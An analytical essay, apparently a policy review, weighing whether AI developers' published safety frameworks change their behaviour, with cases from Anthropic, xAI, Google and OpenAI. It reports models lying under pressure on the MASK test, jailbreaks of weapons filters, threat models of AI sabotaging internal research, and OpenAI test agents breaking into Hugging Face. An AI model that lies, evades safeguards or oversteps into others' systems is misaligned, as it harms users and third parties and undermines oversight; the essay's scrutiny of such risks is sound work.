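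The defenders of voluntary policies never claimed they would be enough. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) called such policies a first step and said voluntary commitments would probably be insufficient. Paul Christiano, who helped refine the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that they were no substitute for regulation, though he thought even early ones reduced risk by making protective measures more urgent. This answers the charge that supporters wanted to avoid regulation, but legislators may still have asked for less because frameworks were already in place.

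Defensive documents can also take up the time of people who could be making AI safer. Power distinguished primary risks, such as a company's accounts being wrong, from secondary risks, such as the auditor being sued. He thought organizations were spending more and more effort on secondary risks. He acknowledged the objection that the two may coincide for a company that depends heavily on its reputation. An AI developer whose model caused a disaster would certainly lose its reputation. But a company that manages its reputation will attend first to the failures people are likely to blame it for, which may not be the most dangerous.

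### Reviews that have to be ready by launch day

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes a more specific version of the argument about staff time. He supports transparency but thinks it is a mistake to require safety information when a company releases a model. Releases are already complicated and rushed. If a report must be finished before launch, managers will press staff to finish it on time regardless of quality. Safety researchers then spend their time inefficiently on work that comes out badly.

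Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from models that companies use internally. By the time a model reaches the public, its developer has very likely been using it for a while, and someone could already have stolen it. Tying safety work to the launch suggests that the danger begins then, and he worries that even people who know better will start to act as if it did, because their deadlines fall at launch. Release-time rules are also awkward to apply to a model that the company never releases. This would matter most if internal models were far ahead of public ones, for instance by more than a year's progress at the 2025 rate.

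Greenblatt would prefer reports every quarter or, failing that, within about a month of a release. They could also cover unreleased models that are more than trivially ahead of the public ones, if the company has used them for longer than a set period. But a report may arrive after the danger it describes, so a company would be relying on its last model's results as evidence about the next one. Greenblatt thinks this is acceptable while progress is fairly slow and continuous, provided that safeguards are strong enough for any model the company might plausibly train in the next six months or so. If AI began to speed up AI research dramatically, that margin would disappear and reports would have to be more frequent.

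Greenblatt thinks that requiring reports before internal use would make the rush worse, and that companies would resist disclosing models they hadn't released. He concedes that requiring reports at release may be the best available option if anything else is too hard to establish.

Defenders can accept most of this argument as advice on timing. Anthropic's periodic risk reports are already close to what Greenblatt wants, whereas California's mandatory report is due when a developer releases a new model. Staff at the companies could say whether that deadline damages the work, if they were free to. A week spent on the report is a serious loss if staff would otherwise have spent it on research into controlling AI systems, but it may be no loss to safety at all if they would have spent it making the next model more capable.

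### Compared with what?

METR claimed in 2023 that good policies, widely adopted, would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with "business as usual". Gallagher instead compares them with rules written by someone other than the developer. Two people could agree on every fact about a framework and still disagree about its value if one compares it with having no framework and the other with a stricter law.

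If the alternative is no documents at all, the skeptics have to show that the documents do more harm than good, not just that they are weak. Even a vague promise or a partial report gives the developer's critics something to cite. The harm from reassuring people and taking up staff time would have to outweigh that benefit.

Defenders of today's self-written frameworks have more to prove if the alternative is stricter law, because the frameworks look poor beside the systems Gallagher describes. Her model is financial auditing in the United States, where a non-profit board of experts writes the accounting standards and a federal agency oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, in which the government would decide what results it wants from AI companies and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

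But no such institution exists for AI, and it might not work as well as it sounds. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that California was right not to prescribe the content of frameworks, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) reaches a related conclusion about voluntary environmental and labour standards. When it is hard to see what companies do or what effect it has, standard-setters tend to write uniform, concrete rules to prevent cheating, but such rules suit complicated and varied situations badly. Making companies do what they have committed to can therefore make it less likely that their actions achieve the standard's goals. A law that required one particular set of AI tests might get every company to run them, including on models whose dangers the tests don't measure.

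Wijen also noted that voluntary standards perform better when legislation supports them, which is a reason not to treat the two as rivals. Stricter law may also have been unachievable. Gallagher herself writes that getting any law passed required working with the industry's existing approach, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Supporting the displacement argument would require evidence that legislators were willing to go further and held back because the companies already had policies.

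The right comparison has also changed. In 2023 a developer could have published nothing, so METR's comparison with business as usual made sense. Now that California requires large developers to publish a framework, a defender of those frameworks has to show that they are better than what the law could require instead. The comparison with publishing nothing still applies to periodic risk reports, which remain voluntary.

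## Does publishing a commitment change what the developer does?

A published commitment could make AI safer most directly by getting the developer to do something it would otherwise have skipped or put off. Nobody can observe what developers would have done since 2023 without safety frameworks, so the nearest substitute is testimony from people who watched the decisions. The most detailed testimony that a commitment worked comes from Anthropic.

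### What changed inside Anthropic

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, is for models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It requires defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

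Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). He believes the company would not have made them as resistant without this policy or one very like it. Researchers prioritized building the necessary filters largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers also had to fit the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep running costs low. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Claude on other platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, only some of them would have prioritized the work, and the protection would have been weak.

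The effect on security was mixed. Karnofsky says the policy led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and to concentrate on protecting model weights. Staff worked hard to limit how fast data could leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to smuggle out a file as large as a model. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the policy's security standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders, and he says Anthropic probably meets that weaker standard even without the data limits.

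Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky worked on it and found that collecting the information in one place showed the company where its biggest weaknesses were. Later, when colleagues discussed exempting a customer from the filters or changing how they worked, people often pointed out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". This is probably the best evidence so far that a self-protective document can improve safety. Wanting to avoid an awkward explanation made the staff reluctant to weaken the safeguards. But Karnofsky doesn't describe a particular change they dropped for this reason.

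### How far to trust the account

Karnofsky has an interest in the policy's reputation, though he is frank about his doubts. He isn't sure the jailbreak defences were worth the effort, and he concedes that the researchers might have found something better to do. But his account also helps him defend the rewrite, since he says the achievable goal worked and the distant ones, which he wanted to replace, didn't.

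He also has no comparison case. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. The overlap in timing fits two explanations. Anthropic might have done the same without its policy, for fear of a disaster or a lawsuit, or the other companies might have acted because they had frameworks too.

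Anthropic's strongest filters cover the uses that its policy singled out, as one would expect if the policy drove the work. But the policy singled out those uses because they were especially dangerous, so they might have received the most attention anyway.

People also disagree about how much protection the work provided. One critic who replied to Karnofsky's post believed that about ten hours of effort would still jailbreak basically any model, a small obstacle for anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. The critic admitted to having thought about the question for only about five hours and said there might have been progress behind the scenes. Anthropic also later admitted leaving 133 million contractor chats unfiltered, starting in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. The gap was still open when Karnofsky praised the defences in February 2026. This shows that an insider's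 favourable account can miss a significant failure, though not that the filters were useless, since contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public.

The policy might have had the same effect without being published. Karnofsky thinks it worked mostly because everyone in the company knew that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. But leaders could support an unpublished goal just as firmly, and he expects staff to be motivated by annoyed managers and poor performance reviews as well as by public embarrassment. The remark about the next report is better evidence that publication mattered, although the board was also going to read that report.

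Karnofsky expects the effect of a commitment to vary by company. He thinks it probably has little or no effect at a company that cares little about risk and made the promise to look good, and that such a company will probably abandon the commitment once it would clearly constrain what the company does. He thinks frameworks have most of their impact through employees who take them seriously, though outside pressure might lead an indifferent company to hire such people. Self-protection therefore seems compatible with real improvement when it is one motive among several, but may not be when it is the only one.

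### Scoring the White House commitments

One insider's story can't show how companies behave in general. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report their models' limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what the sixteen companies had done to keep these commitments.

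The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting threats from its own staff. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points in the summary and full marks in the detailed table.

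These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence in what the company had published. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence of it and scored badly. This matters most for security, where a company may have good reasons to keep its methods secret.

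The scoring could also be too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, which helped make the labelling commitment the highest-scoring, at 92%. The researchers also gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company did something else that contradicted those steps. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

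The scores also can't show what the companies would have done anyway. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, but they probably would have done so without the commitments, since Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly rewards it. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's normal business practices already fitted the commitments better. Measuring the effect of signing would require the same scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories report on their progress after six months, partly to clarify whether they have changed anything.

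The evidence is also old. It stops before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and before California's law took effect.

The scoring does bear on the argument from embarrassment, which works only if outsiders can see when a company breaks a promise. At least fifteen months after most of these companies signed, researchers searched hundreds of documents and found public evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised.

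### xAI's limit on dishonesty

A promise with a number in it, such as xAI's 50% limit on the MASK honesty test, is much easier to check than one without. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) said it planned to publish an updated version within three months. The updated version, which contained the limit, came out after six months, in August (xAI, 2025).

The MASK test has about a thousand questions. The tester asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressures it to lie and counts how often it contradicts that belief. xAI dated its framework August 20. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for the coding model.

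xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible. It had taught the model to answer every question that didn't clearly express an intent to do something prohibited, and a model trained this way may go along with a request to say something false. The company added that it intended the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

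Gallagher took this to mean that the limit did not apply to a coding model. But xAI never mentioned the limit in the card, so it neither claimed an exemption nor admitted a breach. Its explanation is also hard to reconcile with its statement in the same card that it ran most of its usual tests because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as a coding agent does.

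xAI had a better defence available. At the end of the August framework, xAI allowed that for some types of release the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might release to trusted defenders. On a generous reading, that passage could cover a coding model, in which case the release broke no promise. But xAI would have had to say openly that the model had missed the limit and explain why the benefits justified releasing it anyway, and it did neither in the card.

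The coding explanation was not available for the next model. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published that September, the company reported a rate below the limit when the model reasoned before answering and above it when the model answered immediately. Customers could use it either way. Three of the company's cards, including xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), give these results for the models they introduced:

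| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) |
| Grok 4.20, several agents together | April 2026 | Not reported |

The Grok 4 Fast card contains another discrepancy. In its framework, xAI said that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users, in the standing instructions they receive before each conversation. In the card, xAI first said it had done this for Grok 4 Fast, then said that the deployed instructions contained no explicit warning against deception. Adding a warning lowered the rate of lying to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. xAI recommended that developers who needed a truthful model add the warning themselves, so it apparently left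 this simple measure to customers despite having promised something similar.

By April 2026 xAI was reporting a better figure, 27% for Grok 4.20 compared with 43% for Grok 4. It said the new model was possibly more honest because it had become better at following instructions, and that the company had also penalized deception during training. The limit may have encouraged that work, but xAI doesn't claim it did, and most developers would want a model to follow instructions better even without a limit. xAI published no score for the version in which several agents work together because the test interfered with the agents' instructions, so readers couldn't tell whether that version met the limit.

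xAI (2025) had repeated the limit unchanged in the framework it updated on December 30 to comply with California's law. xAI (2026) then dropped it from the version that took effect on June 30, and put no other number in its place. Since the single-agent score in April was well inside the limit, the company doesn't appear to have been escaping an imminent breach. It also kept running the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) included MASK results in August, and xAI corrected them five days later.

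In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critic on the website AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, even perfect compliance would have done very little to reduce the most serious risks. A week after publishing the post, the critic noted that xAI had not replied.

The case suggests that a clear public standard isn't enough to change a developer's behaviour. xAI chose an undemanding limit, published a result far above it within a week, and released the model. The documents still informed the public, since xAI had published both numbers and outsiders easily found the problem.

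### Google's Deep Think update

Google promised to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance" but set no numerical threshold, which makes the dispute over its February 2026 update to Deep Think harder to settle. Gallagher treats the update's much higher score on an abstract reasoning test as a material increase.

Google first replied that the existing evaluations applied because the updated mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro. This doesn't answer the objection, because Google's promise depends on how much better the system performs, and a system can improve a great deal without a change to the underlying model, for example by spending longer on each problem.

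The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because Gallagher compares the updated Deep Think with ordinary Gemini 3 Pro and not with the earlier Deep Think. Some of the gap may come from the mode itself rather than the update. A better score on abstract puzzles is a reason to look for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show that the system has any.

Google's second reply was that it had done additional safety evaluations. If that is true, Google kept its promise as Gallagher quotes it, because the quoted words commit Google to evaluating the system, which it may have done without publishing the results. If Gallagher is right that Deep Think was already running on the unannounced Gemini 3.1 Pro, people used a new model for a week while Google pointed to tests of the old one. That would be a much more serious failure, but the evidence for it is mainly the timing of the two releases.

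xAI probably broke its commitment, and Google may or may not have broken its own. xAI's commitment looks worse because it was precise enough that a failure to meet it would be clear, but that precision doesn't make it a worse commitment. A developer that wants to avoid embarrassment can learn from the two cases that it is safer to write "material increase" than "less than 1 out of 2".

### When having to explain a decision improves it

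People at Anthropic hesitated to weaken safeguards because someone would have to explain the change, but xAI went ahead with a release after someone explained a bad result. Psychologists have studied why expecting to explain a decision sometimes leads people to decide better and sometimes only makes them better at justifying what they decided.

In 1989 Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger published an experiment in which people gave their views on controversial political questions. Some expected to remain anonymous. Others expected to justify their views to someone they knew was liberal, someone they knew was conservative, or someone whose politics they didn't know. The researchers also varied whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after stating their position.

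People who knew the listener's politics and hadn't yet committed themselves tended to move their opinions towards the listener's. People who didn't know what the listener thought considered more sides of the question and looked for weaknesses in their own views, which the researchers called pre-emptive self-criticism. But people who had already committed themselves put most of their effort into justifying their position, which the researchers called defensive bolstering.

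Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that having to answer for a decision encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people need to know that they will be accountable but not know what the audience wants to hear. The audience needs to be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason for asking, and be more interested in how people reached the decision than in how it turned out.

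Accountability can also make some errors worse. In some of the experiments, people who expected to have to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because ignoring any information seemed hard to defend. A developer writing a very long system card might make the same mistake by giving equal space to every test, including those that provide little evidence about the danger.

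These experiments mostly tested individuals who had little at stake, often students. An AI company makes decisions in committees, under deadlines, with billions of dollars involved. The money could strengthen the temptation to defend a decision already made, while disagreement among colleagues might weaken it. The findings are therefore more useful for judging which reviews to treat with suspicion than for predicting what a particular company will do.

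### Reviews written before and after the decision

Suppose a team begins its safety review before managers decide whether to release a model. The team knows that specialists outside the company will read the review, but not which weaknesses they will look for. This comes close to the favourable conditions. Staff have a reason to find the weaknesses in their own argument before the specialists do, and they can recommend more testing or a delay without contradicting anyone's decision.

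If the same team starts writing after managers have promised the model to customers, it will look for reasons why a bad test result matters less than it seems to, and an intelligent team can usually find some. The team may believe those reasons, because bolstering in the experiments affected how people thought, not just what they said.

Readers can't tell from a document's date which kind of review it is. A system card published on launch day can reflect a decision managers made weeks earlier. xAI ran its honesty test on the final version of Grok Code Fast 1. At that point it could delay the launch or explain the score, and it chose to explain. The card looks like bolstering, although nobody outside the company knows when xAI decided to release the model.

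A report published after the event can influence decisions beforehand if staff know it is coming. Anthropic had already activated ASL-3 when it published its report on the safeguards, so based on the research, we would expect the report to defend that decision. But when staff later discussed exemptions, they hadn't yet decided and knew that another update would follow. The same document could therefore be defensive about the past and encourage self-criticism about the next change. A one-off report can't have this effect, so this supports Ryan Greenblatt's proposal for regular reports, provided that staff think about the next report while making a decision and that the report will cover that decision.

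The audience may be a bigger obstacle than the timing. Developers know fairly well what many of their readers want to hear. Regulators want to know that a company followed its procedures, and investors want to know that nothing will delay the product. In the experiment, people who knew their audience's views tended to simply adopt them. A developer that does the same will write a reassuring document for each group without much examination of its own reasoning. It would have more reason to examine that reasoning if a knowledgeable reviewer could question any part of the argument, including parts the company hadn't thought to defend.

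The research also gives some support to reviewing how a company reached its decision, but Lerner and Tetlock were concerned with whether people had reasoned well. Anthropic's yearly compliance review would therefore give staff a reason to think harder only if the reviewer asked whether the tests supported the conclusion.

Severe consequences for missing a commitment can also discourage honest reviews. Embarrassment works only if missing a commitment hurts, but by Karnofsky's account the prospect of a forced pause also put pressure on Anthropic's staff to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. He expects them to find it easier to be honest in the company's risk reports now that an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers a drastic, self-imposed penalty. That change may make the reports more honest, but it also gives the company less to fear from an unwelcome conclusion. One way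 around this is to give the job of judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold to people who aren't responsible for the consequences.

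## Does a commitment bind if its author can rewrite it?

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The company has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It does not have to give outsiders advance notice, so critics may first learn of a weaker rule when it is already in force.

A promise can have value even if its author can easily change it, because changing a published rule can be slower and more embarrassing than quietly dropping a private one.

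### From a promise to pause to public goals

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set safeguards for each level of dangerous ability. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left those from ASL-4 up largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. Holden Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic also warned it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

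Two of the eight revisions, versions 3.1 and 3.3, mainly redefined thresholds. The other six loosened some rules and tightened or added others:

| Version | Loosened | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests due after six months of improvements to a model, not three; an AI's ability to copy itself and adapt no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; internal reports on abilities and safeguards |
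| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for help to state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause whatever competitors do | Regular risk reports; a public roadmap |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The Trust can demand outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers |
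| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular staff; reports may run 30 days behind events | Anthropic must disclose that redactions exist |

Anthropic loosened some of its commitments at convenient moments. It doubled the testing interval just after exceeding the old one by three days, explaining that the short interval had led to rushed tests. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level's tests by the time it built models at the level below, on the grounds that thresholds do not come in neat groups. Two months later it activated ASL-3. By then, the old promise would probably have required it to define tests for ASL-4.

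The change on May 14, 2025 drew more criticism because it came eight days before Anthropic announced ASL-3. Until then, the ASL-3 rules against theft of model weights explicitly excluded only one group of insiders, highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called this a minor revision to a footnote. Ryan Greenblatt objected that it might not be minor, since outsiders couldn't tell how many employees had enough access to fall outside the standard.

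Anthropic defended the change by describing the dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. The biological threat depended on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft, so the few employees capable of stealing the weights made little difference. The main danger from a model that could do AI research was that it might sabotage work inside the company, which didn't require theft.

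Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic recommends the industry list but doesn't commit to following it alone. For AI that can dramatically speed up research, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even the best-resourced states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic's own list includes completing ambitious research projects on security. At this threshold, the company used to promise a level of protection and now mostly promises to work towards one.

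### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such a trial finished. Second, governments had shown less interest in AI safety than the company had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

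Anthropic acknowledged that, because it had never properly defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, it could instead have defined them to be easy to meet. It rejected this option as contrary to the policy's spirit. Easy definitions would have been a much harder change to notice, because the promise to pause would have stayed in the document but lost most of its force.

Karnofsky went further and argued that the commitment had been a bad idea. He saw no plausible way to meet the later security standards in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone, some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and the company would struggle to convince the public that its models were dangerous when its own evidence was unclear. He thinks a pause by one company might be right in some circumstances, but he isn't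 confident that anyone can define them in advance.

The roadmap is supposed to replace some of the lost pressure. Its goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic tries to make them achievable. One was to find ways past its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal with an automated system on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and it might have built the system anyway. But this is consistent with Karnofsky's view that people work harder towards a goal they think they can reach.

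### The people who relied on it

Many critics of version 3.0 accepted some of these arguments and still thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One of them, replying to Karnofsky's post, reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens when they sang. Employees had also told the critic to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Mowshowitz also thought people had relied on a promise, and some who replied to Karnofsky said that people had chosen jobs partly because of it.

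The same critic recalls predicting this outcome to Anthropic employees, online and at events. The critic told them that no company moving at Anthropic's speed could protect its models from state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it. The employees dismissed this and said the company was on track. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that outsiders with some knowledge of security could already see that the promise was unrealistic.

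Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He doubts that many people can point to a specific assurance they relied on, and he wants readers to judge each revision by whether the new rules are better. He always considered the 2023 policy only a first attempt, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had known people would treat it as sacred.

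Judging revisions only on their merits would make the original promise almost pointless. People asked for commitments because they didn't trust a company to judge the merits fairly once billions of dollars depended on the answer. But Karnofsky is probably right that Anthropic knew too little in 2023 to write a rule worth keeping in every circumstance. If so, its worst mistake was to let people believe it would keep the rule. It could have described the policy as its current intention, though that would have impressed fewer people.

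Researchers at GovAI moved from a negative view of version 3.0 to a more positive one, so even specialists who follow these policies closely found the rewrite hard to judge at first.

### Escape clauses and the power to amend

The designers of these policies had expected competition to make some promises hard to keep. METR's 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, would have let a developer continue without the required safeguards only if it believed that its competitors' work posed unacceptably high risks and it had tried every other way to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have had to admit the danger.

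Anthropic amended its policy instead of making such an admission. When it announced version 3.0, Karnofsky said he didn't think the catastrophic risk from existing AI was high, and the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, hadn't yet arisen. Strict conditions in an escape clause do little to constrain a company that can rewrite the whole document on easier terms.

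Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause. He decided against it partly because he expected that the admission would alarm nobody, and that other developers would therefore conclude they could drop their own commitments as soon as those became inconvenient. Other developers may have drawn the same conclusion from the rewrite.

Under Anthropic's current policy, its duty to delay depends on its competitors. The company promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make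 a strong safety argument. It must then match their precautions. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies, so uncertainty about competitors can now be a reason to carry on. Under the old policy, uncertainty about safety was a reason to stop.

One clause in OpenAI's framework works more like the original idea. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it introduced the clause in April 2025, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. This trigger is easier to check than Anthropic's because outsiders can see when a competitor releases a model, but OpenAI still decides whether the model is high-risk and the safeguards comparable. The clause also has a weakness that Anthropic's second situation avoids,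 because a single careless company could give OpenAI grounds to lower its standards even if every other developer was careful.

### What publication achieved

The public promise didn't stop Anthropic from changing its mind, but it may have slowed the company down. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. The company activated ASL-3 during that year, while the old rules still applied. Karnofsky says the delay shows that Anthropic can't revise its policy whenever it likes, but he doesn't say how much of the delay came from fear of public criticism and how much from the ordinary difficulty of rewriting a complicated policy.

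Publication also let outsiders compare the old text with the new one, see exactly what they had lost, and quote what employees had said about the policy. The criticism was still going on in October 2026, eight months after the rewrite, when Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitment in a list of complaints about the company. According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered him at length with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety. If the policy had been an internal memo, Calvin might never have known that the commitment had been dropped.

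After version 3.0 came out, readers pointed out that "doubling" the rate of AI progress could mean two different things, and that it wasn't clear whether Anthropic could still pause when the policy didn't require it to. Anthropic clarified the wording on both points in April in response, but the changes were small and neither restored the commitment.

The embarrassment doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with the investors who bought its shares that November. They may not have cared about the commitment, or may have been pleased to see it dropped. The people who felt let down were mostly researchers, campaigners and some of Anthropic's own staff.

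The rewrite is evidence against the claim that publishing a commitment makes it binding, but it supports the weaker claim that publication helps people notice when a company changes its commitments. It may also lead other companies to promise less, if they expect critics to treat a first draft as permanent. Karnofsky's remark about the less ambitious policy he would have written is a warning of this.

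### Thresholds that are expensive to cross

Karnofsky's most important argument for the rewrite was that the promise to pause put pressure on Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If he is right, a commitment can fail without anyone breaking or rewriting it, because the staff who apply it may never conclude that its conditions have been met.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 suggests that the size of the penalty for crossing a threshold affects how a company handles a borderline result. A lower threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a detailed argument about the risk from misalignment but didn't have to pause. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective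 than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic could be cautious when that meant writing a report, but it could hardly have paused for several months on the same evidence.

The next threshold is dramatic acceleration, when AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' worth of progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is nine times a year. Two such years give a gain of 81 times, which Anthropic would expect in a single year at double the pace. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

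In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. On November 10 the company told investors that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably didn't meet the threshold by itself.

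The announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once an unwelcome conclusion no longer forced it to pause. But AI research may simply have sped up enough to make the conclusion unavoidable. METR had also just published an investigation, based on extensive access to Anthropic's data, which estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

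The honesty may also have undermined the threshold's purpose. Under the old policy, a finding like this would probably have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, but now the company has more freedom to decide what to do. It did postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei presented this as a voluntary step that no incident had prompted. A company can evidently delay a model without a binding commitment, but it can also choose how long the delay lasts.

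### Telling a revision from a moved goalpost

A ban on rewriting would also prevent improvements. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the kind of training that makes models act more independently. It also said it was working on a framework to codify this.

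By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These changes made its practices stricter, and critics would have had little reason to insist on the old rules. But the break-in seems to have prompted the changes, so they are weak evidence that a framework improves safety by itself.

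Four questions help to separate an honest revision from goalpost-moving:

- Did the change come shortly before the old rule would have applied?
- Does the developer's reason depend on something it learned after writing the rule?
- Did the developer record the change and explain it, so that readers could compare the two versions?
- Was the developer about to fall short of the old rule?

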